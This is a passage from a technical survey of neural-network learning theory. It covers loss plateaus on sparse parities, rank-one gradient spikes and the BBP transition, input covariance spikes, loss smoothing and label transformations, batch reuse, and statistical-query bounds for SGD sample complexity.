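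This takes so long because the noise in each update is much larger than the average movement. For d = 101 and k = 4, if the neuron's activity stays close to its initial pattern, each example moves a relevant weight by 0.0004 on average, with noise of about 0.7, both in units of the learning rate. The accumulated drift is a tenth of the accumulated noise after 30,000 samples and equals it after about three million.

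Barak and colleagues call this *hidden progress*. They tracked it with one number, the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Even while the loss was flat, this number rose visibly differently than it would from noise alone. For the sine-wave neuron, the Fourier gap also grew during training, which the theory doesn't explain.

A plateau can occur even without gradient noise. To prove this, the team analysed a simplified product network. It divides the d inputs into k equal groups, with one relevant input in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k-1 relevant weights. If all of them start at the same value v, then

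rate of growth of v = v^(k-1)

The overlap in a single-index model with exponent k follows the same kind of equation. For k = 3 and v = 1 at time t = 0, the solution is v = 1/(1 - t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

The network's accuracy depends on how v compares with the irrelevant part of each sum. If a group has 10,000 inputs with weights of ±1, the irrelevant part is typically about 100. The error falls from 50% to 49% only when v reaches about 35, at t = 0.97. The network therefore stays near chance accuracy for 97% of its training time and becomes perfect in the last 3%. For k = 4 and groups of the same size, the near-chance period is more than 99.9% of the training time. The theorem applies when k is at least 3 and the product of the starting relevant weights is positive, which is true of half of all random starts.

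Some networks learn without a plateau. When the activation was the k-th power, networks with 1,000 neurons and large batches improved steadily from the start, but ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size. The labels also matter, because a target that also contains products of fewer inputs gives the network something easier to learn first.

Barak and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with repeated passes over a fixed dataset instead of fresh examples. With datasets of intermediate size, the networks first fitted all the training examples and only much later became accurate on new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. Weight decay reduced the number of examples needed, but too much stopped the networks from learning.

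### Plateaus in transformers

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for progress that the loss did not show in a small transformer trained to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For each output, the transformer's attention, which determines how much each position draws on the others, has to select the right two numbers. The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually during the plateau, well before the loss dropped.

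Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Starting with the final attention weights removed the plateau, while starting with the final weights of other parts of the network did not. These interventions are stronger evidence than the growth curves alone because they show that slow learning of the attention pattern causes the delay.

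The link to large language models is weaker. During the plateau, the small transformers tended to repeat the same output, and their internal representations of different positions became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu found both symptoms early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly available language models. We can't tell from these symptoms whether the language models were slowly amplifying a sparse feature.

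### How much depends on the starting weights

The exact formula for the Fourier gap requires weights of equal size, but practitioners usually draw starting weights from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. Barak and colleagues computed the gaps for such weights numerically with d = 15 and found that the gaps were often comparable to the majority function's. They used a weaker definition of the gap, which guarantees finding at least one relevant input but not all of them.

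For large k, the starting weights determine whether the network can learn the parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that with Gaussian weights, the average squared coefficient of degree k is below 6·exp(-k/4). As a result, noisy gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights fails on any parity with many more than log d relevant inputs. The majority function can have far larger coefficients, and its coefficient for the product of all d inputs shrinks only as a power of d. Abbe and colleagues prove that starting weights of ±1 allow such a network to learn the parity of all d inputs in polynomial time, while Gaussian weights do not.

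Neither result rules out learning small parities from Gaussian weights. For k = 4, Shoshani and Shamir's upper bound on the squared coefficient is 2.2, which is no constraint because a squared coefficient can never exceed 1. The ±1 weights therefore seem to be a convenience for the proof in the range the experiments covered.

The theory has a larger gap for small batches. Barak and colleagues prove a result for batches of one example only for the simplified product network, with a bound of about (d/k)^(2k-1) steps. For k = 3, this bound grows as d⁵, while the Fourier gap suggests d² samples. All these counts assume independent examples. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) reports that if each input differs from the previous one by a step of a random walk, a network can learn any parity of fixed k in about d steps, using batches of about d examples and a specially designed loss.

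### Replacing precision with width

A gap of order d^(-(k-1)/2) is typical of neurons that sum all d inputs. A neuron that sums only s of them has larger coefficients, of order s^(-(k-1)/2), so a less precise gradient can detect them. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, used this to work out how width can replace gradient precision.

A neuron with s inputs can reveal a relevant input only if the other k-1 relevant inputs are among those s. The relevant inputs aren't known in advance, so the network needs enough neurons that, for any k-1 inputs, at least one neuron receives all of them. About (d/s)^(k-1)·log d neurons are enough.

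For d = 100 and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms, one neuron with all 100 inputs has a signal of about 0.01, which takes 10,000 samples to detect. If each neuron has 10 inputs, the signal is about 0.1 and 100 samples are enough, but covering all the pairs takes 100 neurons. In both cases, the number of samples times the number of neurons is d^(k-1), or 10,000. Edelman and colleagues also used neurons with few non-zero starting weights in their earlier proof that width can replace data.

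Singh and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. It applies to *effective width*, the number of independent functions needed to approximate what all the neurons compute, so duplicate neurons don't count. It also ignores the signs of the weights, so a million neurons with weights of ±1 on every input count as one. This may help explain why Barak and colleagues found so little benefit from very wide networks. If the signs do count, the proven lower bound is weaker by a factor of d, and it is unclear whether a network could benefit from the difference.

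The trade-off between samples and width is less certain than the one between precision and width. The theorems assume a bound on the worst-case error in each gradient entry. To convert precision into samples, Singh and colleagues treat training as averaging the gradient at fixed weights, but SGD changes the weights during training. The network with few inputs per neuron also uses an update rule designed for the proof.

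They trained networks in the ordinary way on parities of 3 inputs out of 5, 7, 9 or 11. The effective width, summed over all training steps, grew roughly as d², as predicted. This is weak evidence for the exponent, because d² increases less than fivefold over this range and their method gives only an upper estimate of the effective width. In further runs with 10 inputs, greater effective width kept reducing the time needed to fit the training examples, but beyond a certain point it no longer reduced the time needed to classify new examples correctly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the output layer of a wide network fits the training examples so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer.

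## Does the dominant direction in a layer come from the task, the inputs or the noise?

All the neurons in a layer train on the same examples, so their gradients share a component. After one large training step, this component can be the strongest direction in the layer's weights. It may point towards the feature or towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, or it may come from noise in the sample.

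### Why the first gradient is nearly rank one

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study a two-layer network with random starting weights. They hold the output layer fixed and take one gradient step on the first layer, using squared-error loss. An example with input x and label y then pushes the weight vector w_i of neuron i in proportion to

(y - output)·a_i·σ'(w_i·x)·x

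Here a_i is the neuron's weight in the output layer and σ' is the slope of its activation function. The network's output is close to zero at the start, so the error is nearly the label itself. The slope differs from example to example, but its average μ is about the same for every neuron. If we replace the slope by this average, the gradient step moves neuron i in proportion to

a_i·μ·(average of yx)

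Every neuron moves along the same vector, the average of label times input, by an amount that depends on its output weight. The rows of the update matrix are therefore all multiples of one vector, so the matrix has rank one.

The variation in the slope adds another part to each neuron's gradient, which can be as long as the shared part when n is comparable to d. The shared part adds up across the layer, but this one doesn't because it points in a different direction for each neuron. Ba and colleagues prove that the layer's gradient differs from a rank-one matrix by only about 1/√n of its size, up to logarithmic factors, where size means the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, an activation function with a non-zero mean slope, and a width, input dimension and sample count that all grow in proportion.

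The first step therefore adds a *spike*, a single strong direction, to an otherwise random weight matrix. The spike can be strong even if no neuron changes much. Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, and each neuron's weight vector has length 1. The output weights a_i are then about 0.01 in size. A rank-one update that stretches some vector by a factor of 2 moves a typical neuron by only 0.02, or 2% of its length. Such a spike still stands out clearly in the whole matrix, as the next calculation shows.

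### How much of the spike is signal

The average of yx contains a signal only if the label has a linear part, which for a single-index model means an information exponent of 1. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, give the overlap between the spike and the true direction. If the labels average to zero and a share s of their variance is linear, their formula becomes

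overlap = 1/√(1 + d/(s·n))

| Samples n | All of the variance linear | Half linear | A tenth linear | None linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |
| d | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10d | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0 |

For fully linear labels, these are the same cosines as in the example with 10,000 inputs. The non-linear part of the label acts as extra noise, so halving the linear share has the same effect as halving the number of samples.

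A non-zero mean in the labels also acts as noise. Labels generated by a ReLU have a non-zero mean, and their linear part makes up half of their mean square, so the overlap at n = d is 0.58. Subtracting the mean first raises the linear part's share to 73% and the overlap to 0.65.

If the label has no linear part, the average of yx is only sampling noise. For labels with variance 1, its length is about √(d/n), like the noise in the linear example. A large enough step still adds a spike to the weights, and the spike is stronger with less data. A strong spike alone is therefore not evidence that the layer has learned a feature.

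### When a spike stands out from randomness

A random matrix has strong directions of its own, which can hide a weak spike. In the earlier example of a layer with as many neurons as inputs, the random starting weights have singular values of up to about 2. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions.

A theorem by Ba and colleagues describes the effect of adding a rank-one update of strength θ. If θ is below 1, the largest singular value stays at 2, and the overlap between its direction and the update vanishes as d grows. If θ is above 1, a single value separates from the rest, at θ + 1/θ. For θ = 1.1, this value is 2.01, barely outside the random range, and its direction has an overlap of 0.42 with the update. For θ = 2, the value is 2.5 and the overlap is 0.87.

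This sudden change is the *BBP transition*, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. It adds a second loss of signal to the one from sampling noise, and the two losses multiply. With n = d, half-linear labels and θ = 2, the update has an overlap of 0.58 with the true direction, and the strongest direction in the weights has an overlap of 0.58 × 0.87, or about 0.50.

The same transition occurs in data. Suppose that the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + L. We can look for that direction without labels by taking the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, which is the direction in which the sampled inputs vary most. This works only if L exceeds √(d/n).

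With four times as many inputs as samples, the threshold for L is 2. Even if every true variance is 1, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is about 9, because with so few samples some direction always appears to vary a lot. A spike with L = 3 has a true variance of 4 and produces an eigenvalue of about 9.3, just above that level. Its eigenvector has an overlap of about 0.49 with the true direction. With L = 1.5, the top eigenvector contains essentially no information about the spike. More data lowers the threshold, and for L = 3 the overlap rises to 0.82 at n = d.

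### What the size of the step changes

Ba and colleagues distinguish two step sizes. With a small step, the spike is about as strong as the random weights, and each weight changes by a negligible fraction. A step larger by a factor of about the square root of the width changes the weights by amounts comparable to their starting values. After the step, they retrain the output layer on fresh data by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

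A small step lowers the error at any fixed ratio of samples to the input dimension d, provided that the labels and the activation function both have a linear part. But the network still can't do better than the best linear predictor, which leaves 27% of the variance unexplained for ReLU labels. With a large step, the network can do better than this for some link functions, even with only about d samples.

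Cui and colleagues calculate that, after a large step, the retrained network can compute non-linear functions of the input's component along the spike, but only linear functions of everything else. In one simulation with 2,000 inputs, 2,000 neurons and tanh labels, the function the network learned along the true direction was a straight line without a first-layer step, but closely followed tanh after a step on 2.5d samples. Their calculation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and treats part of the trained weights as random, but it agrees closely with their simulations.

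*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) cites earlier work on intermediate step sizes, which grow as N^α, where N is the width and α is between 0 and 1/2. The error drops at a series of thresholds. The first is α = 1/4, where the network becomes able to use quadratic functions along the spike, and the second is α = 1/3, where it can also use cubic ones.

### What a second step adds

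One gradient step produces only one useful direction. If the label is a sum of functions of several directions, the spike points along a weighted sum of those directions, with weights given by the functions' linear parts. A direction whose function has no linear part is missing from the spike. Moniri and Hassani work out how much of this a second step can correct.

Let ŷ be the linear prediction formed by the first step, which is the input's component along the average of yx. The first step shifts neuron i's weighted sum by an amount proportional to a_i·ŷ, so the neuron's slope now depends on ŷ. Expanding the slope in powers of ŷ splits the second gradient into several rank-one pieces, whose input-side directions are the averages of yx, yŷx, yŷ²x and so on.

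Each extra power of ŷ makes a piece weaker. If the two step sizes grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, the piece containing ŷ^j has a strength of about N^(α₂ - j·(1/2 - α₁)). It can stand out from the random weights only if this exponent is not negative, so the number of new spikes is at most α₂/(1/2 - α₁), rounded down. For example, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4 allow at most two. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are no new spikes, and two steps on the same batch have the same effect as one step with their combined learning rate.

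Whether the new spikes carry signal depends on whether the second step uses fresh examples or reuses the original ones. If the labels are z³ - 3z, they have no linear part, so the first spike is noise. On fresh examples, the prediction ŷ is then unrelated to the labels, and Moniri and Hassani prove that none of the new directions aligns with the feature. On the original examples, ŷ is related to the labels, because each input's own label contributes about d/n times its value to the prediction. The average of yŷ²x therefore contains a multiple of the average of y³x, which has a component along the feature because y³ has a linear part.

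The experiment used 14,000 inputs, 40,000 samples, 20,000 tanh neurons and the step sizes above. For an odd activation such as tanh, the coefficient of the yŷx piece is zero, which leaves one new spike beside the original one. When the second step reused the batch, the second-strongest direction in the weights aligned with the feature, but with fresh data no direction did. In both cases the strongest direction was the noise from the first step, so inspecting only that direction would have missed the feature.

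The proof covers only two steps with a fixed output layer and polynomial activations and link functions. But it shows that noise can dominate a layer that also contains the feature.

### When the inputs have a dominant direction

The networks above received inputs with equal variance in every direction. A high-variance direction in the inputs can speed up learning if the label depends on it, but training on the unit sphere can still fail. In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain why and work out how many samples are enough once the training method accounts for the variances.

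Their negative result concerns a ReLU neuron whose weight vector stays on the unit sphere. For information exponents p above 2 and a wide range of spike strengths, the weight vector's overlap with the true direction never rises above about 1/√d, even with unlimited data and an input spike exactly on that direction.

The failure comes from the squared-error loss, which includes the average square of the neuron's output. This term doesn't depend on the direction of w when the variances are equal, but with a spike, turning w towards the true direction makes w·x vary more, which increases the term and raises the loss. Near the start, this pushes the overlap m back towards zero with a force of about m/2, while the labels pull it up with a force of about (√L·m)^(p-1). For p = 4, L = 25 and m = 0.01, the push is 0.005 and the pull about 0.0001, ignoring constants. More data does not help, because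 both forces are part of the population gradient.

Dividing w·x by its standard deviation over the inputs, much as batch normalization does, removes this push because the output then has the same average size for every direction of w. The spike now helps, because the outputs for a random w and for the true direction both depend on the same strong component of the input and are therefore correlated from the start.

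Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also consider *preconditioning*, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance so that the strong direction doesn't dominate the updates. The table shows their guarantees for p = 4 when the spike's overlap with the true direction is d^(-0.25), which equals 0.1 at d = 10,000.

| Spike strength L | L at d = 10,000 | Samples, normalization only | Samples, with preconditioning |
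|---|---|---|---|
| no spike | 0 | d⁴ | d⁴ |
| d^0.2 | 6 | d^4.4 | d⁴ |
| d^0.4 | 40 | d^3.9 | d^3.1 |
| d^0.8 | 1,600 | d^3.2 | d^1.6 |

A weak spike gives no benefit, and without preconditioning it makes the guarantee worse. Once the spike is strong enough, its exact angle to the true direction no longer matters. As L approaches d, the inputs remove the difficulty created by the link function, and the sample counts fall towards d³ with normalization alone and towards d with preconditioning, whatever the information exponent.

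These upper bounds come from the cruder kind of argument that gives a bound of d^p samples for equal variances, although one-pass SGD needs only about d^(p-1) in that case. The d³ bound with normalization alone therefore improves on one-pass SGD with equal variances only when p is above 4. The gain from preconditioning is more convincing.

Unlabelled data can help further if we use it to estimate the spike direction. Starting w in that direction lowers the sample complexity guarantee for L = d^0.4 with preconditioning from d^3.1 to d^1.3. This estimate is possible only above the BBP threshold, but for a spike this strong it takes far fewer than d unlabelled samples.

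### When the task and the inputs compete

The input spike also enters the gradient directly. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) show that when the inputs have a spike, the first-layer gradient of a two-layer network has up to two strong directions. One is the average of the network's error times the input, with the input's spike component removed. At the start of training, if the network's outputs are small, the error nearly equals the label, so this is then the task direction of Ba and colleagues. The other is the input spike, which appears even if the errors are uncorrelated with it, because each neuron's slope varies with the spike component and prevents the contributions from cancelling.

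Which direction dominates depends on the variance of the input spike relative to the rest of the inputs. If this relative variance is below about √n, where n is the number of samples, the gradient is close to rank one and normally aligns with the task direction, although it can align with the spike if the errors correlate strongly with it. Between √n and n, both directions can stand out. Above n, the spike dominates. The simulations use 750 samples, so the boundaries are at about 27 and 750, ignoring constants.

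The activation function affects the relative strength of the task and input directions. In simulations with a weak spike, the task direction was much fainter for ReLU than for smooth functions of similar shape. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so it responds more abruptly to the spike component. Adding a little random noise to the inputs made the task direction reappear. Penalizing the output's sensitivity to the first-layer weights instead strengthened the input direction.

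Sonthalia and colleagues found both input-driven and task-driven gradients in image data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the dominant input direction is strong enough that the theory predicts the gradient will follow it, and the measured gradient did. Heavy input noise weakened this direction and made the task direction more prominent. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used features from a pretrained network as inputs. These features have a weaker dominant direction, and the gradient followed the task.

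The balance can also change during training. With a spike of intermediate strength, the strongest gradient direction came from the task at first and from the inputs later. The loss fell smoothly through this switch, which the theory does not explain.

### When learned features beat ridge regression

A direction that stands out in the weights doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculate when it does for networks without non-linear activations. These networks can only compute a weighted sum of their inputs, so ridge regression on the raw inputs is a natural baseline.

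They take one gradient step in a very wide network and then fit a ridge regression to the features from one layer. The step adds a rank-one term to that layer's matrix of similarities between examples. The term's coefficient grows quickly with depth, from 1 in the first layer to 5 in the second, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth.

The resulting predictor equals the ordinary ridge predictor multiplied by a factor of at least 1. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions to suppress noise, and it shrinks them most along weak directions, in which the inputs vary little. Multiplying by the factor restores the strong directions, in which the inputs vary more, while the weak ones remain shrunk. This helps if the strong directions contain the signal, but it also amplifies any remaining noise.

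Let r = n/d be below 1, let ρ be the overlap between the input spike and the true direction, and let σ² be the variance of the label noise. The learned features beat ridge regression with the best possible penalty whenever

(1 + Lr)²/(L(1 + L)(1 - r)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + Lr)³/(L(1 + L)(1 - r)³)

For r = 0.2 and L = 10, the signal-to-noise ratio ρ²/σ² must be between 0.13 and 0.48. If σ² = 1, the overlap ρ must therefore be between 0.36 and 0.69. For L = 1, the lower limit on the ratio is 1.13, which no overlap can reach when σ² = 1. As L grows, the lower limit falls towards 0.06 and the upper limit disappears.

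The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learned features may also outperform ridge regression outside this range. But Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that if the inputs have no spike, or if the spike is at a right angle to the true direction, nothing the extra step produces can outperform ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance.

This doesn't contradict the advantage that Ba and colleagues found for inputs with equal variances. Their network gained by fitting the non-linear part of the label, which a linear network cannot do. A linear network can gain only from structure in the inputs that is related to the task.

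## How few samples could suffice, and why does plain SGD need more?

One-pass SGD needs about d^(p-1) samples to learn a single-index model with information exponent p ≥ 3, although about d samples are enough in principle to determine the direction. Small changes to the training method close much of this gap. Smoothing the loss reduces the number of samples to about d^(p/2), and transforming the labels can bring it close to d. How much a transformation can help depends on the *generative exponent* q, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce.

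The table gives the counts for d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms.

| Link function | p | q | Plain one-pass SGD | Smoothed loss | Transformed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ - 3z | 3 | 1 | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ - 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |
| z²·exp(-z²) | 4 | 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |

### Smoothing the loss

For z³ - 3z, the population loss falls in proportion to m³, where m is the overlap, so its slope is proportional to m² and almost zero at the start. In *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, Damian, Nichani and colleagues replace the loss at each weight vector w with an average over other weight vectors. They generate each of these by adding λu to w, where u is a random unit vector perpendicular to w, and rescaling the result to length 1. The average is over weight vectors, not data, so each step still uses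 only one example.

Their theorem allows λ to be as large as d^(1/4), or 5.6 for d = 1,000. The weight vectors in the average then have a cosine of only 0.18 with w, so the smoothing reaches far across the sphere. Before rescaling, their overlaps with the true direction vary symmetrically around m with a variance of about λ²/d. The average of the cubed overlaps is therefore

m³ + 3m·λ²/d

The new term is linear in m, so the slope no longer vanishes at m = 0. Rescaling makes the signal at m = 0.03 about six times smaller than without smoothing. But the noise becomes about 180 times smaller, ignoring constants, because the gradient on a single example changes sign from one weight vector to another and mostly cancels in the average. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves about 32-fold, and the sample count falls from a million to 32,000.

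This advantage ends at an overlap of about d^(-1/4), or 0.18 in this example. Plain SGD can then take over, because starting from that overlap it needs d^(p/2) samples, according to the warm-start formula of Braun and colleagues.

With a much larger λ, the smoothed gradient approaches the average gradient over the whole sphere. For z³ - 3z, this is nearly proportional to the average of

y·(|x|²/d - 1)·x

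For this link function, the plain average of yx contains no signal about u. The extra factor adds one, because an input with a large component along u is slightly longer than usual. With 32,000 samples and d = 1,000, the average with this factor has an overlap of about 0.3 with u, ten times that of a random start.

### Letting noise do the smoothing

Wei, Damian and Lee (2026), in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, obtain the same average without smoothing the loss. They run Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with extra random noise in every step, on a fixed dataset. The noise is strong enough that the weight vector wanders over the whole sphere, and its overlap with the true direction stays around 1/√d throughout. The gradient biases this motion only slightly, but averaging the weight vector over all steps cancels the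 random motion and leaves the bias, which points along the average gradient over the sphere.

For even p, the average position is zero by symmetry, so Wei and colleagues instead use the direction in which the positions vary most, which takes about d^(p/2) samples. For odd p, averaging alone takes d^((p+1)/2) samples, which for p = 3 is d², no better than plain SGD. With only d^(p/2) samples, the average reaches an overlap of about d^(-1/4), and one-pass SGD can finish from there with about d^(p/2) more samples.

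The method needs less data but much more computation. For p = 3, the proof requires a run longer than d³ time units, or a billion at d = 1,000, although the noise removes the influence of the starting position in about 0.002 units. Wei and colleagues conjecture that SGD with small batches can reach the same sample count without added noise. Damian, Nichani and colleagues had a similar idea. Over short periods, the noise in SGD spreads the weights around a reference point, so their long-term movement follows a smoothed gradient. It is still unknown whether this natural smoothing is strong enough.

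### Transforming the labels

With the squared or correlation loss, the label y enters the gradient only as a multiplier. The population gradient therefore depends on y only through averages of y times a function of the input, and these averages can be zero even when y contains plenty of information about the feature.

This happens for z³ - 3z. The label is above 2 exactly when z is above 2, and below -2 exactly when z is below -2, so an extreme label reveals the sign of z. Extreme labels make up 4.6% of the examples and contribute +0.86 to the average of y·z, but the other examples contribute -0.86, which cancels the signal. Chen and colleagues prove that for polynomial link functions, multiplying by y cancels the signal in this way at every degree below p.

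To recover the signal, we can replace the label with +1 if it is above 2, -1 if it is below -2, and 0 otherwise. A linear function of z explains about 26% of the new label's variance. The formula of Cui and colleagues gives an overlap of 0.45 with n = d samples and 0.71 with about 4d, which is about 3,900 samples for d = 1,000. Plain SGD takes on the order of a million samples at that dimension.

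The number of samples needed depends on how the label is transformed. Cubing the label also lowers the information exponent to 1, but a linear function of z explains less than 1% of the variance of y³, so reaching an overlap of 0.71 would take about 110d samples, or 110,000 at d = 1,000.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues introduced the generative exponent, q, in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024). According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), q is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. It can't be lower than 2 for an even polynomial because any function of the labels is also even in z and so has no linear part. Chen and Meka found a method that learns polynomial link functions from about d samples. As Damian, Nichani and colleagues describe it, the method keeps only the examples with large labels and looks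 for the direction in which their inputs vary most. It doesn't work for bounded link functions because it relies on polynomials being able to produce very large values.

When q is above 2, the best known efficient algorithms take about d^(q/2) samples. One example is z²·exp(-z²), which has q = 4. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes such functions as "extremely fine-tuned". It also divides the functions with q = 2 into two groups. When the labels are very noisy, efficient methods can still learn the first group, but for the second they need many more samples than are necessary in principle.

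None of this helps with sparse parities, because their labels take only the values +1 and -1, and every function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

### Using a batch twice

Ordinary training can implicitly transform the labels when it reuses examples. Suppose SGD takes one step on an example and later returns to it. The first step moved w by the learning rate times y·σ'(w·x)·x, where σ' is the slope of the neuron's activation, so it shifted w·x by the learning rate times y·σ'(w·x)·|x|². Since |x|² is about d, a learning rate of order 1/d shifts w·x by an amount proportional to the label.

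The gradient at the second visit contains the slope of the activation at the shifted point. If c·y is the shift, with c treated as a constant for simplicity, expanding the slope gives

y·σ'(w·x + c·y) = y·σ' + c·y²·σ'' + (c²/2)·y³·σ''' + …

The right-hand side contains powers of the label, so the second step acts on transformed labels. If y = z³ - 3z, then y³ has the linear Hermite component that y lacks. The effect disappears when the second step uses fresh examples, as in the two-step experiment of Moniri and Hassani, because the shift then doesn't depend on the example's own label.

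Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), study batches whose size is a fixed multiple of d. For some tasks, one-pass training with such batches needs more steps as d grows, while two steps on the same batch are enough. This explains part of the benefit of repeated data, but Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026), point out that one-pass SGD would gain just as much if its loss were suitably modified.

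### Reusing the whole dataset

For even functions such as z², using a batch twice doesn't lower the exponent, because q is already 2. One-pass SGD uses about d fresh samples for each of the roughly log d doublings of the overlap. Full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the entire dataset, could in principle use the same d samples for every doubling.

Kovačević and colleagues prove that this works for a truncated version of z² but not for z² itself. They first consider the correlation loss on the unit sphere. For z², the update direction is w multiplied by a fixed matrix, the average of 2y·xxᵀ, so repeated steps turn w towards the matrix's top eigenvector. With unlimited data, that eigenvector is u, because the matrix has an eigenvalue of 6 along u and 2 in every direction perpendicular to it.

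With limited data, a single example with a very large label y can dominate, because it produces an eigenvalue of about 2y·d/n along its own input. With d = 1,000 and n = 4d, the largest label is typically about 13, so this eigenvalue is about 7, which exceeds the eigenvalue of 6 along u. With d = 1 million and the same ratio of samples to dimension, the largest label is about 27 and the eigenvalue about 13. The ratio must therefore grow as log d to keep these eigenvalues below the one along u. With far fewer than d·log d samples, full-batch training on z² ends in a direction unrelated to u, so it has no advantage over one-pass SGD.

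Truncation replaces z² by a constant once it exceeds a limit M, in both the labels and the neuron. No single example can then dominate, and if M and n/d are large, a number of samples proportional to d is enough to bring the overlap close to 1. In the proof, the largest eigenvalue stays near 6 and the next one near 2 for every weight vector, a separation like that in the BBP transition. One-pass SGD still needs about d·log d samples for the truncated function, at least with learning rates up to about 1/d.

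Simulations agree with both results. With M = 8, plots of overlap against n/d for different values of d nearly coincide, while without truncation the ratio n/d needed for a given overlap grows as log d.

Another theorem covers ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, without constraining w to the sphere. With the truncated function, noiseless labels and very small starting weights, w converges to the true direction and length in about log d steps, using a number of samples proportional to d.

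The benefit is modest at realistic sizes, since log d is only about 7 at d = 1,000. The guarantee also requires a constant times M⁴·d samples, and M⁴ is 4,096 for M = 8. The simulations of the squared loss used 10 samples per dimension, so the guarantee seems far too cautious. It is unclear whether full-batch training gains more when the information exponent is above 2.

### Statistical queries

Theorists often study the limits of gradient methods with *statistical queries*. In this model, the algorithm requests the population average of some function of the input and label, rather than seeing individual examples, and receives an answer with error at most τ, the tolerance. In a *correlational* query, this function is the label times a function of the input alone. The gradient of the squared loss consists of such averages plus a term that depends only on the inputs.

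Averages over n samples have errors of about 1/√n, so the required tolerance τ gives a rough sample count. For correlational queries, there are many candidates for the direction u, and two random ones have a cosine of about 1/√d, so the labels they generate have a correlation of about d^(-p/2). Because these labels are nearly uncorrelated, no query can have a large average for many candidates. For most candidates, the average is within about d^(-p/4) of its value without any signal. If τ is larger than this, an answer that contains no signal is still within the tolerance and rules out almost no candidates.

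For p = 3 and d = 1,000, d^(-p/4) is about 0.006, which corresponds to d^(p/2), or about 32,000 samples. Smoothing reaches this count, and correlational methods can't do much better. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* shows that the corresponding count for unrestricted queries is d^(q/2).

The loss function determines which queries a gradient can answer. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro show in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (2024) that, for sparse functions, gradients of the squared loss are limited to correlational queries, while gradients of the absolute error are as powerful as unrestricted queries. In one example, each of the d inputs is +1 or -1. The label depends on only four of them and is the sum of every product of three of those four. Learning it takes about d³ queries with the squared loss but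 only about d with the absolute error. The label is 4 only when all four inputs are +1, and -4 only when all are -1. The gradient of the absolute error contains the sign of the output minus the label, which can single out these extreme labels.

Query bounds are proven, but applying them to SGD is a heuristic. The query model lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, whereas gradient noise comes from random sampling. Barzilai and Shamir list several problems for which this difference makes the query bound too pessimistic, including the earlier example in which the label equals one of d inputs. In another, the task is to find a vector v from samples that are each the d × d matrix vvᵀ plus Gaussian noise. The query bound predicts about d² samples, while gradient methods need only about d. The gradient near the starting point is so small that an adversary could erase it, but random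 noise leaves some of the signal.

A query bound can also be lower than the number of samples a particular method needs. The bound for correlational queries doesn't rule out learning with d^(p/2) samples, so showing that plain SGD needs d^(p-1) takes a separate argument.

### SGD as a near-random walk

Barzilai and Shamir give such an argument for ordinary SGD, without the sphere, added noise or queries. For a single neuron, each step adds a multiple of the current input to the weights, so after T steps

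w = starting weights - η·(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T·x_T)

Here η is the learning rate and a_t is the slope of the loss with respect to w·x on example t. If the a_t were fixed numbers, w would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with u would stay around 1/√d. In training, a_t depends on the current example and all earlier ones, which makes the proof difficult.

The proof compares the component of w along u with the total length of w. The noise spreads across d directions, so it increases the length about √d times as fast as it increases the component along u. This comparison fails if a few rare examples have much larger slopes than the rest. Barzilai and Shamir therefore define a *gradient condition number*, the squared largest possible slope divided by the typical squared slope. Their theorem requires this number not to grow much with d.

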